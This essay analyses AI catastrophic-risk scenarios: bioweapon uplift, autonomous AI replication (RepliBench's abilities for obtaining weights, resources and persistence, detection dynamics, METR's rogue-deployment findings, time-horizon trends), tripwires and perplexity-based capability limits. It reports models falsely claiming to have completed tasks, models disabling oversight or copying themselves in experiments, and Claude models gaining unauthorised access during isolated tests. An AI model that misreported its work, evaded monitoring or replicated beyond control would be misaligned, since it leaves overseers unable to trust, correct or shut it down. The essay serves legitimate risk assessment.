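Jetelina is sceptical mainly because all of this was "sped-up knowledge". Somebody still has to grow and handle dangerous organisms, and Jetelina expects that physical work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. The reanalysis weakens the part of this argument about basic skill but not the rest, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do each step without relying on their own earlier work. The trial also didn't cover large-scale production or release, which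 no ethical trial could test in full.

The lone-novice scenario still deserves a low weight because of those missing requirements. Even much better AI advice would not provide a laboratory, and a novice who looks for skilled helpers or restricted materials risks attracting attention. A small group with scientific training that tries to make a known weapon deserves more weight, because it already has the basic skills and AI may supply much of the judgement it lacks. For new weapons, the evidence up to November 2026 suggests that AI speeds up capable teams but does not replace their best people.

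## AI systems that copy themselves and run unsupervised

In autonomous replication, an AI system keeps copies of itself running without human help. Nearly all of this happens on computers, where AI systems are strongest, whereas the biological weapons scenario requires someone to carry out the AI's advice in a laboratory. Sceptics can't appeal to the difficulty of physical work, so they have usually relied on an inability argument: researchers tested the models of the day and found that they couldn't replicate autonomously.

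### Four parts of the task

The most detailed public test is AISI's *RepliBench*, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in April 2025. Its designers adapted the fault tree to replication and arrived at four necessary abilities:

- Obtaining weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and nobody can run a copy of the model without them.
- Replicating onto computers, so that a copy actually works on a new machine.
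- Obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing time to run more copies.
- Persistence, which is keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for a long period.

These headings cover 20 families of tasks. The researchers ran them in closed test environments, mostly with simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies.

None of the seven leading models they tested could do everything. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, or on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Those scores are generous, because a model passed a task if at least one of ten attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, a model with only a 6.7% chance on each attempt gets there half the time:

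1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5.

If a system has to get through four stages and has a 6.7% chance at each attempt, its overall chance is about 1 in 50,000 with one try per stage and 6% with ten. The consequences of a failed attempt therefore matter a great deal, because they can determine whether the system gets to try again. A failure has no consequences in a test, but outside one it may alert the owner of the machine.

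### What failing and passing show

AISI interprets these results using its breakdown of replication into four abilities, and says that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". It does not claim that a system with all four abilities can replicate. Such a system may still fail to combine them against real defences for weeks on end.

This makes testing the parts useful to a developer who wants to show that a model is safe to release. Reliable failure on one part is enough, so nobody has to build a realistic test of the whole scenario, which would be difficult and possibly dangerous.

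But failing one part of a task shows that a model can't do the whole only if that part is necessary and the model failed because it lacked the ability. The results give some reason to doubt the second assumption. Some models said they had completed a task when they hadn't done anything. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. Refusing is good behaviour, but it doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, and anyone with modest skill can train much of the refusal out of an openly available model.

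Other models stopped too early or submitted incomplete work. Better supporting software, which gives a model tools and keeps it on task, can fix some of these failures. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best such software raised average success on a standard programming test by almost 40% without changing the underlying models. An argument that models can't do something can therefore fail even if nobody trains a new model.

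### Whether each part is necessary

The first heading looks indispensable, since a copy without weights is no copy. But a system has to obtain its own weights only if they are secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a person might steal or leak a private one. An agent might even do without weights altogether by copying only its instructions and memory, and paying to use a company's model as any customer does. (That would leave it dependent on the company, which could close the account.)

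A developer with perfect security would block only the routes in which its own model gets out. An open model that is already capable enough could still copy itself and run unsupervised. Security would still help a lot, because it would keep the most capable systems out of the scenario until open models caught up. Open models lag the best private ones by some months, according to outside data that UK AISI cites.

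Resources are harder to do without, but the test on which models did worst in this category covers only one way of getting them. Every model failed to get past a simple check on a customer's identity. AISI thought this would be a significant barrier to using the ordinary financial system without human help, though it expected later models to do much better. A system with a human partner no longer fits the definition of autonomous replication, but its copies would still be running. Pruning the scenario because of the identity check therefore removes only the fully autonomous version and leaves a similar one in which a person helps.

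Every version of this scenario requires computers for the AI systems to run on. Persistence is also necessary if the population of copies has to last for years, but may not be if the copies do their damage in an afternoon.

### Money, machines and defenders

No law of physics prevents software from copying itself. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, spread by itself to several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm was tiny and could run on the ordinary machines it reached, but a leading AI model fills hundreds of gigabytes or more and needs several expensive chips to run at a useful speed. The obstacles to such a model spreading by itself are money, access to computers, detection and competition.

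If running one copy costs $20 an hour, an invented but not absurd figure, it costs about $175,000 a year. A thousand copies would then have to earn about $175 million a year to cover their costs. The population can grow if each copy earns more than it costs to run, and shrinks if it earns less.

Competition from legitimate AI makes it harder for a rogue copy to earn enough money to keep running. Companies run the same models or better ones, and they have bank accounts and customers who trust them. They also compete with one another, which pushes the price of the work down towards the cost of running the model. A rogue copy would have to survive on the remaining profit margin or turn to crime, where it would compete with human criminals who also use AI and would attract the police.

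Detection works rather like the control of an epidemic. Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy sets up before somebody shuts it down. If R is below 1, the population dies out, and N original copies produce a total of

N / (1 − R)

copies, counting the originals. With R = 0.75, a hundred copies would lead to four hundred in all. With R = 1.1, the population would keep growing until it ran short of money or machines. Defenders can therefore win without finding every copy quickly. If they halve the time that a copy typically survives, and it sets up new ones at the same rate as before, they halve R.

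The formula treats each copy as a separate case, which can make the copies seem harder or easier to eliminate than they are. Copies of one system share its behavior and weaknesses, so a method that finds one of them might find most of them in a day. But a few copies that were much better hidden than average could start spreading again after the rest were gone.

METR, the evaluation organisation, examined this scenario in November 2024 under the name "rogue replication". It found no decisive barrier but still lowered the scenario's priority. The absence of a decisive barrier is only a reason not to rule the scenario out. The obstacles are costs and opponents, and either could stop a particular system without stopping its successor. How much attention the scenario deserves is a separate question, which depends partly on whether a system capable of surviving on its own would by then be more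 dangerous elsewhere, such as inside a company that had given it access to everything.

### What the tests have found since

AI models' success rate on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests used simplified tasks and measured what models can do when asked. The institute had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously, and it warned readers not to treat its report as a forecast.

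The lack of spontaneous attempts is mildly reassuring, but the evidence covers only models released up to October 2025, and researchers can count only the attempts they notice. Experiments had already shown that models may try to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere when a researcher sets up a situation where doing so serves their goal. AISI took this to mean that models may be held back from replicating more by a lack of ability than by a lack of motive. Test environments can also fail to isolate models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection.

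In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR judged that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so its evidence was much better than outsiders usually get.

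METR acknowledges weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and companies could remove non-public information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but they concern agents working inside the companies. A system operating outside them would face different obstacles, including having to cover its own costs.

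The limited robustness of such deployments was the only part of the finding that offered much reassurance, and METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### How quickly an inability argument expires

The best-known measure of how fast AI agents are improving is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert would take, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. To find it, METR fits a curve to an agent's results. In its simplest form the curve is

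P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an agent has a 50% chance of completing, not how long it can look after itself. A 50% success rate would be a poor basis for surviving when people want to switch the agent off. If b were 1, an agent with that horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks than it has.

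The figures have nevertheless risen fast enough to spoil most long-term reassurance.

| When | Longest 50% time horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 50 minutes | Original set |
| January 2026 | About 5 hours | Original set, before its revision |
| February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) | Enlarged set |
| November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks with checkable answers |

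Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have been roughly six hours by November 2026, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

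Some inability arguments state how long they hold, which is good practice because readers then know when to stop relying on them. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it concluded that further development would pose low risk on the threat models it considered, provided that trends held. It had extrapolated the time horizon aggressively, but only six months ahead, and it couldn't rule out a sudden jump from a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing.

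In May 2026, before the six months were up, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Once the best models pass most of a test, it can no longer show what they can't do, and a harder test is needed.

If a scenario needs a horizon of H*, and the horizon now is H and doubles every D months, then the inability argument lasts for

D × log₂(H*/H)

months. Say that a system needed a horizon of 160 hours and had one of 20. That is three doublings, which take 21 months at the old pace and less than 11 at the new one. Nobody knows the right value of H* for autonomous replication, or whether a single number can capture it, so this can't date the danger. It does show how little time a large margin buys.

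Measurement errors have little effect on this. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January revision, and used estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. At the latest pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of growth.

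Each doubling of the time horizon may not be the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes were hardly easier than those that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models are now well past 30 minutes, so the easier stretch can't explain why the horizon has kept growing so fast beyond that point.

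### Whether the measure fits replication

A more serious doubt is that METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

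A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's latest pace the gap amounts to a delay of about 18 months if performance on real work is following the same curve with a lag. Naam argues that it isn't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October.

In METR's own results, models also perform worse on tasks where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are still improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

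Autonomous replication mixes well-defined tasks with open-ended ones. Renting a computer or moving a payment means using a well-defined interface, and AISI found in 2025 that models were already good at that. Staying hidden from people who are looking for you has no set solution, and you may not discover a mistake until it's too late to correct. METR's time horizons are probably a fair guide to how well models do the first kind of task, but they probably overstate how well models do the second. This fits the early 2026 finding that agents could plausibly start a small operation but not sustain it.

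Assessors also face the practical problem that careful reviews take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered models from 15 July, a gap of nearly four months, or about one doubling. The review is about AI systems speeding up AI research, but a review of replication would face much the same delay. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

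### From copies to catastrophe

An AI system doesn't hurt anyone just by copying itself. AISI describes possible harms ranging from something like a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. Even the worst of these is far less severe than several million deaths.

The copies would need a way to cause a catastrophe on that scale. They might disable systems that people's lives depend on, which takes skill at attacking well-defended targets, not just neglected ones. They might help make a biological weapon, which takes physical labor, materials and a laboratory. Or they might gather enough money and influence to control institutions. Each of these also requires an aim, either the system's own or one a person gave it. Each is likely to provoke a far more determined search than a spam bot would, so copies that had survived because nobody cared much about them might be shut down after their first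 serious attack.

Running more copies helps with some of this, since a thousand copies can try a thousand targets at once. But METR points out that solving a thousand separate one-hour problems isn't the same as completing a thousand-hour task, and copies of a model share its blind spots. In METR's tests of GPT-5, the agent failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. More copies of the same agent wouldn't have got far with those tasks, at least without a better way of working together.

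Rogue copies would also be outnumbered. Even if they obtained 1% of the world's AI computing, people would still control the other 99%, along with the power stations and chip factories that the copies depended on. The copies could take over only if they were much more capable than the AI systems defending against them, or if those systems joined them.

Replication removes safeguards that other scenarios leave in place. A developer that catches someone asking for help with a weapon can close the account, and it can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. It can do neither once copies are running on machines it doesn't control, and AISI warns that this situation may be especially hard to reverse. If nobody could shut the copies down, that would already be a limited loss of control, even if they only sent spam.

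A loss of control does not require replication either. An AI that runs much of a company with its owners' approval already has computers and money, and has no reason to copy itself elsewhere. Proof that no AI could keep itself running on the open internet would not make that system any less dangerous.

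## How pruning should change priorities among risks

Ruling out a scenario corrects an estimate of its risk but doesn't make anyone safer. If self-copying machines made of diamond can't be built, they were never a threat. The correction is useful because it lets people spend their money and attention elsewhere. Where they should spend them, and whether their estimate of the total risk should also fall, depends on how the routes to a catastrophe relate to each other.

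### Two ways for routes to combine

Suppose there are four routes, with chances of 2%, 3%, 5% and 2% of leading to a catastrophe over some period. (The numbers are invented.) If different people would attempt each route, and one attempt has no bearing on another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 11.5%.

Removing a 2% route lowers this to about 9.7%. Almost all of that route's share disappears because the people who would have tried it don't switch to another route.

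Now suppose that all the risk comes from one capable and hostile actor, which has a 10% chance of existing and would take any open route. Closing one of four routes leaves the risk at 10%, and it stays there until the last route closes.

Misuse by people is closer to the model of separate threats. A cult with a few biology graduates and a state's hacking unit have different skills and aims, so proof that one will fail is little evidence about the other. The model fits imperfectly because people also switch methods, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it turned from biological to chemical weapons. A superintelligent AI seeking to take over is closer to the model of a single actor, since it would have many abilities and could compare the routes before choosing one.

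Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. If q is the chance that the actor exists, and w₁ to wₙ are the chances that each route would work for it, then an actor that can try every route in turn succeeds with probability

q × [1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)...(1 − wₙ)],

assuming that failing on one route tells us nothing about the others. With four routes that each work 90% of the time, the part in brackets is 99.99%, and striking off one route leaves 99.9%. With four routes that each work 20% of the time, it falls from 59% to 49%. So pruning is nearly useless against an actor that could win in almost any way it liked, but it still lowers the risk from an AI that would struggle on every route. And if one failed attempt would expose the AI, it has to choose its best route, and striking off any of the others changes nothing.

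Here is what several changes would do to the original numbers.

| Change | Separate threats | Single actor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 10% |
| Strike off a 2% route | 9.7% | 10% |
| Strike off the 5% route | 6.8% | 10% |
| Halve the chance of meeting a requirement that every route shares | 5.9% | 5% |
| Halve the chance that a hostile AI exists | 11.5% | 5% |

### Where the effort should go

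Among misuse scenarios, it is a good rule to move effort from pruned routes to open ones. If the money that was going to a pruned 2% route can halve the risk from a 5% route, the total for separate threats falls from 9.7% to 7.3%, and this is a drop in the actual risk. The rule would favour work on small groups with scientific training over work on lone novices, for example. But the skills of people working on one route don't always transfer to another, and the likeliest route may not be the one where extra money helps most. Moving effort between routes also achieves very little against a single actor with many good options.

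Defending a requirement that many routes share avoids this problem, because it lowers the risk in both columns of the table. When the threats are separate, halving all four routes even reduces the risk more than eliminating the largest one. Anyone making a biological weapon, for example, needs materials and equipment, whichever AI model gave the advice. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) includes several such defences among its priorities, such as enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment, screening records before DNA synthesis, and better surveillance for outbreaks. It also includes measures that apply to the AI itself, such as filters on the inputs and outputs of biological design software.

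A separate RAND report from August 2026 sets out nine strategies against AI-aided biological weapons. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the strategies target a range of actors who could use AI to design and release a weapon. The report describes the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable if government, scientists, the public health sector and the leading technology companies can develop suitable safeguards. Using several strategies makes sense when the threats differ, since a safeguard that stops a beginner may not slow down a state.

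Defending shared requirements has a weakness, because somebody may find a way to do without one of them and so open every route that the defence covered. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) points out that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening, and that people can modify open models and run them without any company monitoring their use. The commission concludes that no single intervention can close the gaps, and wants to connect prevention and deterrence with detection, response and recovery.

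Others would prioritise resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad portfolio of defences. They see alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) as only one part of it, and resilience as the most neglected part. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on aligning every model or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They also criticise opponents of the AI industry who rely mainly on slowing the technology down.

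In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) expects accidents and misuse involving AI to become a normal part of using it, and recommends preparing for them at every level, from individuals and firms to national government, drawing on civil defence and the preparations for terrorism after 2001. Jackson argues that a country that handles such incidents well could gain more from AI than one that developed it first.

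Resilience has an advantage when nobody is sure which scenarios are possible. Better outbreak surveillance would help against natural diseases even if no terrorist ever got useful advice from an AI. But Jackson's argument is mostly about incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars, far short of a global catastrophe, and it can't simply be scaled up, because recovery assumes that people are still in charge afterwards. Being able to restore the power grid in a week protects a society well against a cyberattack, but much less against an AI that is still inside the grid and watching the repairs.

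Some people therefore think that controlling the AI itself has to come first, and that listing routes to catastrophe is misleading. They argue that a superintelligence would find routes people hadn't thought of, so ruling out the known ones creates false confidence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

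If the single-actor model is right and nearly every route would work, this view is right too, because the chance that such an AI exists is then almost the only probability worth lowering. The view is a weaker guide to the AI systems of 2026, which depend on people for electricity and repairs and would find some routes very hard. It also doesn't address misuse. An AI that did exactly what its user wanted would be under control in one sense, but it would greatly help a user who wanted to start a pandemic. Even someone who cares only about control needs some list of requirements, at least to know which abilities would let an AI escape control.

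### From requirements to tripwires

Developers turn requirements into policy mainly through if-then commitments. A company promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the capability in such a promise a tripwire. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed frameworks by then, but without explaining how they chose their thresholds. Karnofsky proposed criteria for choosing them, and six candidates:

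- advising a non-expert on how to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- enabling a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of those kinds
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
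- automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it.

A capability qualifies only if it belongs to a plausible threat model, might arrive fairly soon and could do enormous damage. Karnofsky looked for a non-trivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The damage must still be likely after people respond to the first incidents. Fraud might fail this test, because banks would invest in better detection once they started losing money.

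In principle, the safeguards should also prevent more damage than they cost, including the benefits people lose when a company delays or restricts a model. Suppose a capability adds a 2% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. A safeguard that halves that chance is worth up to $1 billion. Karnofsky admits that nobody can estimate such chances rigorously, so these decisions will always depend heavily on judgement.

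Karnofsky's list has no tripwire for molecular machines. He mostly kept to abilities that at least some people already have, and left out speculative scenarios in which an AI can affect the world in arbitrary ways. The tripwire for AI research is partly meant as an early warning for AI that could do research in many other fields, presumably including molecular machines. Ruling out molecular machines would therefore free hardly any effort at the companies, since they weren't testing for that ability separately.

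Karnofsky also proposed the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that anyone could run in practice. An example is having an AI guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so a developer would normally run cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires. A model that fails one of those should fail the limit eval too, but as with any pruning argument, that holds only if the skill is necessary. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer would have no practical test left to show it. Karnofsky thinks a company should then act as though the tripwire had been crossed.

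The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes the frameworks as naming in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. Anthropic's thresholds for known and new weapons closely match Karnofsky's first two tripwires, and Anthropic also assesses how far AI could automate AI research. The companies have made some different choices. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion as a tracked category and treated autonomous replication as a subject for further research. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies had much the same public evidence, so the difference probably reflects how each judged the harm that persuasion could lead to.

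A tripwire can also be read as the condition for reopening a scenario. A company that releases a model below the tripwire has ruled out the matching scenario for that model only.

### Limits on overall capability

Somebody has to think of a dangerous capability before they can set a tripwire for it. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed an approach that doesn't require this foresight. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.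 Altman and Brockman didn't say where to set it, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, following Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of text that actually came next, then over N pieces

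perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always divides its probability evenly among ten possibilities has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Companies often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well.

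In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company by publishing its loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which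 Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how a company could cheat a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, though it might be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but could miss a subtler one. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit prevented them from using. Capability could then jump if the limit were lifted or one company broke it.

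They still think the limit would be better than nothing, and there is some evidence of how much it could slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies under a limit, a capability that would otherwise arrive in two years would take a little under four. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, especially once companies had nowhere else to put their effort. A scenario pruned only because of a limit is therefore postponed, and it might become feasible again faster than it was ruled out.

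Limiting computing power instead also has problems. Kaplan disclosed in an article that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a limit set at that level would have missed them.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This partly brings required capabilities back into consideration, because nearly every secret takeover requires an AI to evade monitoring, and faster AI research could supply abilities that an AI still lacks. Limiting these two is useful against loss of control but less useful against misuse, because a model can give dangerous advice without evading monitoring. A limit on general capability would catch that model only if it were set low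 enough to block many harmless uses too, so a tripwire for the particular danger still seems necessary.

### The costs of being wrong

Pruning can go wrong by dropping a real risk or by keeping an impossible one. Keeping an impossible risk can also lead to deaths, if the money spent on it would otherwise have reduced a real one, even though this mistake sounds far less serious than dropping a real risk.

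Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that a route is closed, and would give it a 2% chance if it were open. The remaining risk is

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%.

If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, that is 10,000 expected deaths, and a defence that halves the risk saves 5,000. If the same money could cut an equally deadly 5% route to 4.9%, it would save 10,000. The analyst should move the money, despite a one in twenty chance of being wrong about the closed route. With a better defence for the doubtful route, or a worse one for the likely route, the answer could be the opposite. (These numbers are invented too.)

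For a 0.1% route to extinction, the same calculation gives eight million expected deaths. That figure would seem to justify guarding against almost any extinction story anyone can make up, and nobody can guard against all of them. Guarding against a 0.1% route should therefore be compared with other ways of reducing the risk of extinction, and it will often be the worse option here too.

Wrongly keeping a scenario is easier to correct than wrongly striking one. A government that wastes money on an impossible weapon this year can stop next year, but nobody can go back and prepare for a pandemic that has already happened. This is a good reason to keep some watch on a struck scenario, though not to keep paying for a full defence. If a full defence costs $100 million a year, and a check costing $1 million has a 90% chance of giving warning in time, the check keeps most of the protection for a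 hundredth of the price. Karnofsky similarly argues that people can adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible, without waiting for a tripwire.

A scenario can safely be pruned because AI systems lack a required capability only if warning that they were close to gaining it would come before people had to start building a defence. At the latest pace, AI time horizons double three times in less than 11 months. If a system is only three doublings short of the capability, a defence that takes two years to build would come too late even if work started now, however often people checked the system's progress.

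What to check after dropping a scenario depends on why it was dropped. For molecular machines, it would be enough to follow the published research and reopen the question if somebody built a useful three-dimensional structure by positioning molecules, or got a machine that isn't based on living cells to copy itself. For lone novices, the 2025 laboratory trial needs repeating with newer models. That is expensive, but acting for years on an outdated result would be much worse. For 256-bit keys, it is enough to watch for attacks that avoid trying every key, without rechecking whether a computer could try them all. It helps to write down the conditions for reopening a scenario when dropping it, before anyone's budget or reputation depends on the answer.

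### Routes that nobody has listed

The 11.5% total assumed that the four routes were the only ones. If unlisted routes add an independent 3%, the total is 14.2%. Removing a 2% route lowers it to 12.4%, and removing all four leaves 3%. As pruning proceeds, a growing share of the remaining risk comes from routes nobody has thought of, so successful pruning is a reason to shift money towards resilience and control, which don't depend on a list of routes.

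The 3% is hard to choose. For accidents and misuse, one could count how many serious incidents had appeared on earlier lists of AI dangers. If a fifth were missing, a reasonable first guess would be that unlisted dangers make up a fifth of the risk, though small incidents may be a poor guide to large ones. Jackson cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that nobody can foresee all the ways in which failures will interact in complex, tightly connected systems, but that argument doesn't help estimate the size of the unlisted risk.

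There are no past cases of superintelligent AI from which to estimate the probability of catastrophe by a route nobody has listed, and that probability could be larger than the total for all the listed routes. The estimate for unlisted routes shouldn't rise when a listed route is refuted, because if every refuted route's probability moved there, no refutation could ever lower the overall risk estimate. If anything, it should fall a little, since each failure is some evidence that workable routes are rare.

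Routes to catastrophe that nobody has imagined may also share requirements with those already identified. Whatever its plan, an AI has to keep its computers running, so tracking how much of that work still depends on people would help against both.
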